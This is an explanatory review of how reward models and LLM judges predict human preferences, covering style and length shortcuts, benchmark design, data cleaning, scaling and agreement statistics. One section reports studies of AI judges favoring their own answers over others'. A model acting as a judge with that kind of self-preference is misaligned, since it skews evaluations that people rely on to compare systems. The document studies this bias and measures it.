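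The two analyses of Arena votes differ on the effect of formatting. In WIMHF, Markdown formatting raises the win rate by 19 points with length held constant, while in style control, headers, lists and bold text have almost no effect once length is included. One likely reason is that style control also adjusts for each chatbot's strength and WIMHF doesn't. If the better chatbots use more formatting, WIMHF's estimate for formatting will include some of the effect of their quality. In style control, some of the effect of formatting can be counted as chatbot strength, because the two are hard to separate when a chatbot formats nearly every answer. The datasets and the definitions of formatting also differ, so neither result reliably estimates how adding headings to a plain answer would change its win rate.

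Researchers could measure the effect of formatting directly by writing the same answer twice, once with headings and lists and once as plain paragraphs, and showing the two versions to randomly assigned voters. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Chen and colleagues' analysis the following year was still observational, and such experiments on people's choices between chatbot responses seem rare.

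In a related test, Singhal and colleagues had a chatbot write eight answers to each prompt, kept the longest, and used a panel of LLM judges to compare it with an ordinary answer. On the RLCD prompts, the longest answers were about twice as long as the ordinary ones (117 tokens against 59) but won only 52% of comparisons. They won 48% on WebGPT and 57% on Stack Exchange, and only the Stack Exchange result was significantly better than even. So extra length was not enough by itself to win consistently with these judges. However, the judges weren't people, and the longest of eight answers differs from the others in content as well as length.

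*Style Over Substance* (2025) comes closer to comparing form with content. In its evaluations, which included both crowdworkers and LLMs, answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The result for short answers is ambiguous, since a short answer also says less. The grammar result is better evidence about form, because a grammatical mistake usually leaves the information intact. Readers notice grammatical mistakes at once, but they notice a factual error only if they know the subject or check.

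## Can reward models judge content, and does scale help?

Votes are a poor test of whether a reward model can judge content, because voters disagree and can miss errors. Researchers also use pairs in which one response is demonstrably better, such as a right and a wrong answer to a math problem. The reward models of 2024 were weak on some of these tests. Newer ones do much better because they are larger and trained on better data. Their accuracy at predicting votes has also risen, but by less.

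### Tests with a known answer

The second half of PPE, the benchmark with 16,038 Arena votes, tests correctness. Its prompts come from five existing tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Each pair has a right and a wrong response to the same prompt, so guessing scores 50%.

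In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran dozens of reward models on both halves. ArmoRM scored only 60.6% on correctness, no better than on votes. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the earlier open reward model with the best average, scored 64.4% on correctness and 64.2% on votes. The correctness labels come from known answers, so differences in taste can't explain why these models often failed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

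RM-Bench, another benchmark from 2024, varies style as well as correctness. In its chat section, the incorrect response contains an inserted factual error. A language model rewrites every response in two plainer styles, so each has a short version, a detailed plain-text version, and a version with Markdown formatting. Matching each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine pairs, which fall into three groups (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, *Patterning in Practice*, 2026). The correct response has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in hard pairs. A model that always picked the more elaborate response would get every easy pair right, get every hard pair wrong, and have to guess on the normal pairs, so it would average 50%.

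The three scores also allow a rough estimate of how much a model relies on style. Suppose the score gap within a pair follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Being correct raises a response's relative score by c on average, and being more elaborate raises it by s. Then

easy = Φ(c + s), normal = Φ(c), hard = Φ(c − s).

Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, and it scored 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4% on the three groups. Those results give a c of 0.54 and an s of 0.67 (half the distance between the easy and hard results on the Φ scale), so an elaborate style affected this model's scores slightly more than correctness did.

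*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by setting one correct response against three incorrect ones, which lowers the chance score to 25%. Most of its 1,865 prompts, which span six domains, are unpublished questions from real users. One domain, Ties, instead has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score all the right answers similarly and above any wrong one.

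A reward model's accuracy is lower when it has to pick the correct response out of four than when it compares pairs. If its scores for right and wrong responses follow overlapping bell curves, a model that gets 76% of pairs right will pick the correct response out of four only 55% of the time. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, one of the best reward models when the benchmark came out, averaged 76.7%. It reached 95.4% at spotting off-topic answers but only 37.2% at checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", which by the same conversion is equivalent to getting about 62% of pairs right.

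RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models choose between responses on other tests. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests. The quality of the models' picks had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores.

### Better data: Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues improved on these results mainly by cleaning the training data. They collected 40 million public preference pairs, nearly all with prompts or responses written by language models, and kept 26 million.

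The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators checked labels over about nine months. They followed written guidelines for each pair and used search engines and chatbots to verify facts and code. The researchers trained a reward model, found human-checked pairs that it got wrong or predicted with low confidence, and retrieved similar pairs from the pool. Several language models then labeled the retrieved pairs, with human-checked examples in their prompts. The researchers repeated this cycle eight times.

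The second stage needed no people. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's label, the label could stay. Otherwise, the language models relabeled the pair. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided another check.

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million pairs without this cleaning barely improved the reward model. With cleaning, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Human checking raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had the guidelines and tools.

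| Reward model | RM-Bench | PPE correctness | PPE votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (2024) | 64.7% | 62.5% | 62.2% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024) | 75.4% | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 74.4% | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6% | 75.1% | 70.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8% | 83.4% | 77.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 96.0% | 87.2% | 79.8% |

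The last model also learned from discarded pairs, with their "chosen" and "rejected" labels swapped. It picks the correct response in 96% of RM-Bench pairs but matches only 80% of Arena votes. Overlooking the kind of error that RM-Bench contains probably explains few of its mismatches with voters. More likely, many of those pairs have no clear error, or the voter missed the error or cared more about something else. The training labels may also contribute, because the annotators followed guidelines about what makes a good answer instead of simply picking the one they liked.

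The 79.8% may overstate how well the model predicts preferences. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family scored only 61.9% on the newer Arena votes in *DualEval*, while the family's three models of that size scored 70.6% to 79.8% on PPE. One possible reason is that the newer votes compare newer chatbots, which may be harder to tell apart. Another is that some of the training data resembled the PPE test. Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter search found no further contamination. However, searches for matching words can miss paraphrases.

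Oddly, the result also depends heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B ended up ten points apart on RM-Bench and seven apart on votes. The quality of the data can't explain that difference, because both models learned from the same 26 million pairs.

### More data: WorldPM

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models improve predictably with size and data, as language models do. They needed far more preference pairs than annotators could supply, so they used votes on internet forums. For each question, they took two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and labeled the one with the higher net vote "chosen".

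They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum and tested it on PPE.

| Training source | PPE votes | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% |
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% |

Always picking the longer response scores 59.8% on the votes. The model trained on Reddit did worse than that, while the model trained on StackExchange and the one trained only on mathematics questions each beat it by three points. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that preferences carry over between subjects. That seems right, but with a lead of three points over a length rule, much of what carried over could be quite simple.

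Close votes did not seem to make the training data worse. A model trained on pairs whose net votes differed by one or two scored 63.1% on Arena votes, compared with 62.5% for a model trained on pairs that differed by 11 or more.

The main experiment used about 15 million StackExchange pairs and models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Throughout training, the researchers measured test loss (the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs) on 12 test sets of three kinds.

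On adversarial tests, where the worse response looks good but contains an error or misses the question, the loss fell as a power law in the number of training pairs for all three model sizes, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by the same percentage.

On the six objective tests, which have checkable answers, whether a model improved depended on its size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on MBPP-Plus and IFEval but got worse on harder tests such as GPQA. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

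The subjective tests used Arena votes, expert annotations from HelpSteer2, and GPT-4's judgments. More training data didn't lower the loss on these tests for any model size, and the loss sometimes rose. The smallest model did worse than the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models, which performed similarly.

Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that style partly explains this. Their models relied less on length and formatting as training continued, while many voters presumably still liked both. To check this, they added measures of length and formatting to the reward score, fitted the weights to the test labels, and recalculated the loss. The 72-billion-parameter model then beat the 7-billion one on Arena votes, but more training data still brought no improvement, which they call an open question.

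HelpSteer2 is evidence against the style explanation. Loss on that dataset didn't fall with more data either, even though adjusting for style barely changed the results.

Label noise could also explain the missing trend. It makes real gains in accuracy look smaller (by half if a quarter of votes go against the majority), and it can raise the loss when a model becomes too confident. However, the style check also rescaled the scores to fit the test labels, which should correct most overconfidence, and the trend was still missing. HelpSteer2 again fits the explanation poorly, because it had several annotators per pair and a consensus check, so its labels should be less noisy than single votes.

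A third explanation fits better, namely that StackExchange votes may contain little further information about what chatbot users like. Size does help when the training data are closer to the test. In the Skywork family, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with Qwen3 raised accuracy on votes from 65.3% to 70.6%, almost as much as on correctness. Wang, Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that size helps. They fine-tuned ordinary 7- and 72-billion-parameter language models, without the forum data, on 800,000 pairs from public preference datasets.

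| PPE test | 7B | 72B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 65.5% | 67.6% | 2.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.6% | 78.5% | 11.0 |
| MBPP-Plus | 72.0% | 81.0% | 9.0 |
| GPQA | 56.8% | 62.2% | 5.4 |
| IFEval | 61.9% | 63.3% | 1.5 |
| MATH | 78.8% | 79.1% | 0.3 |

The average gain on the five correctness tests is 5.4 points. Halving it for noisy labels would leave 2.7, close to the 2.1 points gained on votes. So noise may well explain why model size helped less on votes, but it doesn't explain why 15 million forum pairs stopped helping. The 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on votes rose slightly further, to 68.3%, when training started from the forum-trained model instead.

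### How reward models learn shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it. Length is the usual example. Very early in WorldPM's training, the model was right on 82% of the validation pairs where the longer reply had won, but only 57% of those where the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second slowly rose. The model had learned the common pattern quickly and the exceptions more slowly, so a reward model trained on too little data may keep relying on length.

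The way a model computes its score also matters. Razin and colleagues explain why the implicit rewards of chatbots trained with direct preference optimization depend heavily on exact wording. A reward model with a separate scalar head scores a response from its hidden state, h. If training updates only that head, one training pair changes the score of a new response by an amount proportional to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)).

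The new response's score rises if its hidden state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should get a higher score too.

An implicit reward instead depends on the probability of each token. Making the chosen response more likely raises the probability of its tokens, which leaves less probability for other tokens that could appear in the same places. A paraphrase uses some of those other tokens, so its score can fall.

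Razin and colleagues tested this on statements that a response could agree or disagree with. They wrote four responses expressing agreement, labeled "chosen", and four expressing disagreement. Reward models with a scalar head and implicit reward models both ranked every pair of original responses correctly. On paraphrases, the scalar-head models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. This is far below chance, so training had taught them the opposite of the intended preference for the new wording.

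This was an artificial test with very few distinct responses. With ordinary chat data, implicit rewards were also less accurate on paraphrased and translated responses, but they did as well or better when the subject changed from chat to math or code. The experiments are also evidence against another explanation, that implicit rewards are worse because the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. On a graph puzzle, implicit reward models recognized correct solutions 99.3% of the time but could not produce any.

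### Removing shortcuts

The simplest remedy is to correct the scores afterwards, as Wang, Lin and colleagues did with their style adjustment. For a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, the adjustment raised accuracy from 51.9% to 78.3% on RM-Bench's original chat pairs, but only from 62.1% to 63.3% on Arena votes. The adjustment needs labeled pairs to set its weights, and weights that suit one test may not suit another.

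Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, change the training instead. Their method is called PRISM, but it has no connection with the PRISM study of chatbot users. It measures possible shortcuts in each response, including length, variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o's ratings of traits such as sycophancy. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂R.

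K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ. The model therefore has to score two responses further apart when it can't separate them by style. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each shortcut feature across a batch of responses, which penalizes the model if its scores track length or flattery. The measured traits include helpfulness, which is an odd choice for a shortcut feature.

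Ye and colleagues report that their model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. Yet the model got only 46.9% of the hard pairs right, compared with 46.6% for a comparable reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. One possible reason is that the penalty applies to correlations across a batch, which mixes responses to different prompts. Scores could be unrelated to length across the batch even if longer responses to the same prompt still tend to score higher.

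Wang, Donoway and Murfet changed the weight of each training pair, a method they call patterning. They first sampled many slightly altered versions of their trained Gemma 2 9B reward model. If versions with a lower loss on some training pair also tend to have a lower loss on RM-Bench's hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should help with hard pairs. Formally, the effect of training pair j on a group of test pairs is

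−Cov(loss on the group, loss on pair j − average training loss).

They calculated this for 74,508 training pairs and solved for the smallest set of weight changes that would raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones. About 5% of the weights came out negative, so they swapped the labels on those pairs and retrained the model.

Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard pairs but fell by 14.0 on easy pairs. Overall accuracy barely changed, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 1.4 points. Hard chat pairs improved by 36 points, but code pairs hardly changed. The worst side effect was a 44-point drop in accuracy on easy pairs for safety prompts that deserve an answer. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. A method that favors brevity tends to give such pairs less weight, so the model learns less about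 when refusing is wrong.

Length explains only part of the weights' effect. Weights based on length alone overcorrected, leaving the model more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones. They also lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more than patterning did.

The rough formula for RM-Bench helps in comparing these remedies.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness, c | Style, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
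| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B before patterning | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B after patterning | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 1.87 | 0.23 |

Patterning cut the influence of style by about two thirds but made the model no better at recognizing correct answers. By this estimate, PRISM relies on style about as much as the older Skywork model does. The newest Skywork model relies on style about as little as the patterned one and is far better at judging correctness. Patterning needs no new preference pairs, but it does need a benchmark that isolates the bias. Its weights came from RM-Bench's own pairs, so its gains on that benchmark come partly from fitting the test.

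### Surface cues in the tests themselves

A benchmark with known right answers can still reward shortcuts. Wang, Lin and colleagues noticed erratic results on PPE's MBPP-Plus pairs and compared each answer's length with its correctness. For Claude 3 Haiku's answers, the correlation was −0.62, so the shorter program was usually the correct one. If the two answers were in random order, always picking the shorter one would be right about 81% of the time. For the other three chatbots, the correlation was between −0.13 and 0.05. The researchers dropped Claude 3 Haiku's answers from their tests.

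This cue could hide a reward model's ability as easily as exaggerate it. A model that favors long answers would do badly on Claude 3 Haiku's programs even if it could judge code fairly well, and one that favors short answers would appear able to judge code when it wasn't.

RM-Bench avoids the problem for length and Markdown because every combination of styles appears equally often. Other cues can remain when the right and wrong responses are generated from different instructions, as in Personalized RewardBench, where function words alone helped tell them apart. RewardBench 2 could have a similar weakness in two domains. In Focus, the wrong responses answer an altered prompt, and in Factuality, some come from models instructed to make subtle mistakes. A classifier that uses only style would give a better baseline for these tests than random guessing.

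## Do language models used as judges predict votes any better?

In 2023, LLM judges seemed to predict people's choices about as well as another person could. On more recent Arena votes, they do worse than a reward model trained on earlier votes from the site. Their results look weaker now because the responses they compare have become harder to tell apart and the high early figures left out many of the difficult votes, not because the judges have gotten worse.

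### From over 80% to 60.6%

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on over 80% of pairs, excluding ties. Their main test was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which experts compared answers from six chatbots. Two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, so GPT-4 looked like an adequate substitute for a human judge. On Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with the voter 87% of the time.

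A newer study by Arena (2026), *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, is much less encouraging. Twelve language models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026. Even when all twelve picked the same response, the voter picked it only 60.6% of the time.

Unanimous verdicts ought to be the safest ones. If each judge were right on 60% of battles and their mistakes were independent, a unanimous verdict would be right with probability

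0.6¹² / (0.6¹² + 0.4¹²) = 0.992.

The judges' mistakes are clearly not independent, perhaps because the judges share tastes that voters don't have. Another possible reason is that many voters pick a response that most people wouldn't, which makes all twelve judges wrong at once.

### What changed after 2023

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM judges with MT-Bench's original human labels. With ties left out, the judges matched people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, and the best models from early 2026 did about as well as GPT-4 had. The labels have been public for three years, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training.

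The treatment of ties could matter a lot, since GPT-4's agreement with Arena votes falls from 87% to 64% when ties and order-dependent verdicts are included. If the 2026 study counted tied votes as mismatches, its 60.6% should be compared with that 64%, and agreement hardly fell. For example, if 30% of the votes were ties, the unanimous judges would have matched 87% of the votes that weren't ties (60.6/70). If the study excluded ties, its 60.6% should be compared with the 87%, and agreement fell by 26 points.

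Other evidence suggests that judges match fewer votes now. The best combination of LLM judges in PPE, the 2024 benchmark of Arena votes, matched 68.6% of votes with ties dropped. Part of the difference from 87% arises because Zheng and colleagues left out battles where GPT-4's verdict was unstable, which were probably the hardest battles for it to judge.

A change of raters explains little. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed about equally often with MT-Bench's experts and with Arena's anonymous voters.

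Closer contests probably explain much more. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two chatbots were similarly strong and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. Their six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training in following instructions. PPE included only strong, popular chatbots, and its 68.6% is close to GPT-4's 70% on evenly matched chatbots in 2023. Arena also notes that obvious failures have become less common as models improve, which leaves voters with subtler differences to judge.

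Votes on close pairs are harder for any predictor to match, so the fall in agreement doesn't by itself show that judges are missing anything.

### Reward models pick up something the judges miss

Votes cast at random are equally unpredictable for a reward model and an LLM judge, so it helps to test both on the same votes. If the reward model is more accurate, the votes must contain a pattern that the judge misses.

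Arena reports that the reward model AutoEval uses to cast votes on new chatbots predicts people's preferences "8–10% more accurately" than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models. Arena's in-house reward model scored 75.3% in *DualEval*. If the advantage is similar on the pairs in that paper, the LLM judges would score 65–67% (reading 8–10% as percentage points) or 68–70% (reading it as a ratio). Both ranges are close to the 68.6% from 2024.

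The company that built the reward model made this comparison, but the result is plausible because the model learned from millions of votes on the same site, while an LLM judge gets only general instructions. GPT-4 was at a similar disadvantage on Meta's helpfulness labels, where it scored 58.6% and Meta's own reward model scored 63.2%. In PPE, where the reward models did not have access to Arena's full vote history, the best one scored two points lower than the best combination of LLM judges.

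So voter noise is only part of the explanation. The judges also seem to favor somewhat different qualities in a response than voters do. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) examined this on a site where users upload their own data and compare two complete analyses of it. Three LLM judges reviewed 500 of the pairs that users had voted on. Users picked the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, and the longer report 11.3% more often. The judges more often favored analyses that had used more software tools and produced more files. Their explanations emphasized validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

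A user can see at once that a report has good charts but may never open the code behind it. Some of the judges' mismatches with votes could therefore be cases where the judge detected a real weakness that the user missed. A reward model trained on the votes would learn to score reports with good charts higher, which would make it better at predicting votes without making it better at evaluating data analysis.

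LLM judges also have superficial biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five of them and found that their largest bias was towards a particular style, usually Markdown formatting over plain prose. This bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across the judges, while the bias towards an answer's position was at most 0.04. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral on length.

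Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. This is surprisingly low even for an unbiased judge, because the longer response wins about 60% of Arena votes, and a judge that matched those votes perfectly would show a clear correlation with length. The MT-Bench answers may not follow this pattern, but Soumik's controlled pairs, which deliberately vary style and length, are better evidence of what the judges respond to.

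A biased judge may predict votes better if voters share its bias. Arena voters tend to choose formatted answers, so a judge that slightly favors Markdown may match more of their votes than one that ignores it. The bias lowers accuracy when it is stronger than the voters' own or opposite to theirs.

Better instructions and procedures can recover some of the lost accuracy. Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias, and the most effective one raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference labels by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. An LLM judge's accuracy therefore depends partly on the setup, and a poor result with one prompt doesn't show how well the model could do with another.

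### Tasks with a checkable answer

Norman and colleagues also ran their judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs labeled for correctness instead of preference. The table gives results for six of the judges.

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench (preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 80.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 66.4% |
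| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is 29 points ahead of Llama 3.3 70B on correctness but less than one point ahead on preference. A stronger model can solve a math problem itself and pick the response that reaches the same answer, but it has no comparable way to work out which of two good answers a particular person liked. On MT-Bench, people agree with each other 81% of the time. This puts the accuracy ceiling between 81% and 89%, so judges that score 85% may have little room left to improve.

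The most favorable result for LLM judges comes from a task that is easier still. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, gave 54 language models a question, a chatbot's response and the correct answer. The models scored how well the response matched the correct answer, and three human experts did the same for all 1,994 responses. Han and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

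κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The average kappa between two experts was 0.801. To reach the top tier, a model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. The researchers then added it to the group of three experts and calculated kappa for every pair of raters. The model passed if its average kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the experts' average. Of the 54 models, 36 passed the first test and 27 passed both. Four of the 27 agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another, by over one standard deviation.

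The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary; with a cutoff of 1.96 standard deviations, 33 models would have passed. The standard deviation is also a weak estimate, because three experts form only three pairs. Even so, a large share of the models were about as good at this task as the experts.

Grading answers well against a known correct answer doesn't make models equally good at predicting preferences. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa in the study, 0.813, but ranked second from last among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges on JudgeBench. A model that is given the correct answer only has to check whether two texts mean the same thing. On JudgeBench it has to find the correct answer itself, and open-ended preference questions often don't have one.

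The human standard also differs. Han and colleagues' experts had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks to continue, and attended weekly evaluation sessions. Annotators trained this way learn to apply the same rule. If two outcomes are equally common, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so a kappa of 0.80 corresponds to 90% agreement. The 72.6% agreement between OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers corresponds to a kappa of 0.45. A judge could therefore match the human agreement rate on preferences and still get more than a quarter of individual choices wrong.

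Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is hard to compare across studies that treat ties differently. Norman and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, where raw agreement is 79–85%. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with two equally common outcomes, 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.70. The lower figures probably also count tied comparisons, which the raw agreement leaves out. If a fifth of the human labels are ties and a judge never declares one, 85% agreement on the rest becomes 68% overall. Chance agreement is then 40%, and kappa is 0.47.

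### Do judges favor their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own responses higher than they deserve. Arena found that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those responses. For example, if voters picked a model's response in 40% of its battles, the model would pick its own response in 68% of them when acting as the judge.

A judge that often picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because a strong model's answers may really be better. To test for bias, researchers need a separate estimate of quality. Arena's comparison uses human votes, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use trusted "gold" judgments. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, caution that people and language models may use a rating scale differently. If a judge gives every model high scores, comparing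 only its scores for its own answers with human scores would make it look biased toward itself.

Another way to test whether judges favor their own answers is to compare each judge's rankings with those of the other judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. The judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Every judge favored its own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest.

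This method removes the effect of any quality that all the judges detect and any preference they all share. It can't remove the effect of what an individual model has learned about medicine. A model that has wrongly learned that some drug is the best treatment will recommend it, and will also rank that recommendation highly no matter who wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this kind of error by comparing how often a judge votes for its own incorrect answer with how often it votes for another model's incorrect answer. If the rates are similar, the judge is bad at the question rather than favoring itself. On 37,448 queries, only 51% of earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

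*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested whether judges favor answers from their own model family and found no detectable self-preference in one of its datasets, in which three models had answered the same questions. For each question, the researchers took the difference between a judge's score for one answer and its average score for all three. They then subtracted the same difference in the human scores, to remove quality as people saw it, and the average effect among judges from other families, to remove tastes that LLM judges share. The remaining preference was between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations for the three families, and none of these values was distinguishable from zero.

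The two results are compatible. The medical study tested each judge on its own answers, while the other study tested model families, and a judge may respond less to a related model's answers than to its own. The medical study also didn't subtract human scores. Self-preference seems to occur in some settings, but its size depends on the judge and the baseline.

Judges favoring their own responses can't explain much of the disagreement between voters and Arena's judges when all twelve judges picked the same winner. Each battle has only two responses, so at least ten of the judges had no response of their own to favor.

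### Consistent judges can still be wrong

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. A program that always picks the first response would repeat its verdicts perfectly, but it would match only half the votes if the responses were in random order.

Two of the judges Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave consistent verdicts but favored one position. Both scored at least 0.95 on a measure of how well repeated verdicts match, where 1 is perfect. But when every pair appeared in both orders, Qwen picked the response in one position 69% of the time and Gemini did so 62.5% of the time. An unbiased judge would pick each position 50% of the time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) similarly describes two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with a human panel's ratings.

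Agreement between different judges is better evidence than one judge's agreement with itself, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ. When the mistakes of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging n judges reduces random error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, twelve judges are worth 12/6.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers often train them on similar preference data, so correlated mistakes are to be expected. Using judges from different families should help somewhat, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families tracked human ratings better than one large judge did.

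Judges can also agree with people about how responses differ but disagree about which is better. In one example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 language models and seven people compared two responses. Nearly everyone who saw a difference found response A warmer and more persuasive and response B more direct. The language models preferred A by 15 to 6, while the people preferred B by 4 to 3. With so few people, the 4–3 result is practically a tie, but the judges' much clearer majority did not reflect how divided the people were.

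The same could be true of Arena's unanimous verdicts. If people were split 60.6 to 39.4 on each of those pairs and the judges always picked the more popular response, they would match 60.6% of votes without ever being wrong about what most people prefer. If people nearly all agreed, 60.6% would mean the judges picked the response few people preferred on more than a third of the pairs. Arena has only one vote on each pair, so we can't tell which is the case.

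## Can a judge that misses many single votes still rank systems correctly?

Yes, as long as its mistakes don't favor some AI systems over others. The reward model ArmoRM matched only 60.6% of Arena votes, but when *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) used it to rank 63 systems, it ordered about 90% of the pairs of systems as Arena's voters did. In a 2026 study of nine systems, the judge GPT-6 Luna ordered only 58% of pairs as voters did, which is little better than guessing.

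A judge can get many single verdicts wrong and still rank systems correctly if its errors cancel out. Researchers therefore distinguish between verdict-level agreement, which is about single pairs of responses, and system-level agreement, which is about which systems are better.

### What averaging does to random errors

Suppose voters prefer system A to system B in a share w of their battles, and a judge reverses each vote at random with probability e. The arithmetic is the same as for errors in the test labels:

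reported win rate = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = w(1 − 2e) + e.

The measured win rate's distance from 50% is then (1 − 2e) times the true distance. The measured rate is closer to 50%, but it stays on the correct side as long as the judge is right more than half the time. If A's true win rate is 55% and e is 0.35, A's measured win rate is 0.55 × 0.3 + 0.35 = 51.5%, so A still leads.

The price is a larger sample. The standard error is again about 0.5/√n, so a distance of d from 50% equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, when

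n = (0.98 / d)².

For the votes, d is 0.05 and n is about 384. For the judge, d is 0.015 and n is about 4,270, eleven times as many. Even these samples would give a significant result only about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. The judge would put A ahead 72% of the time with 384 comparisons and 97.5% of the time with 4,270.

### A judge can be less noisy than a voter

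Real judges don't reverse votes at random. Suppose that 65% of people prefer one of the two responses to every prompt, and the judge always picks that response. It still misses 35% of votes. If A has the more popular response on two thirds of the prompts, A wins ⅔ × 0.65 + ⅓ × 0.35 = 55% of people's votes, as before. But the judge picks A 67% of the time, so by the formula above it needs only about 35 comparisons. Of two judges that each match 65% of votes, one could therefore need about 35 comparisons and the other 4,270 to reach the same conclusion.

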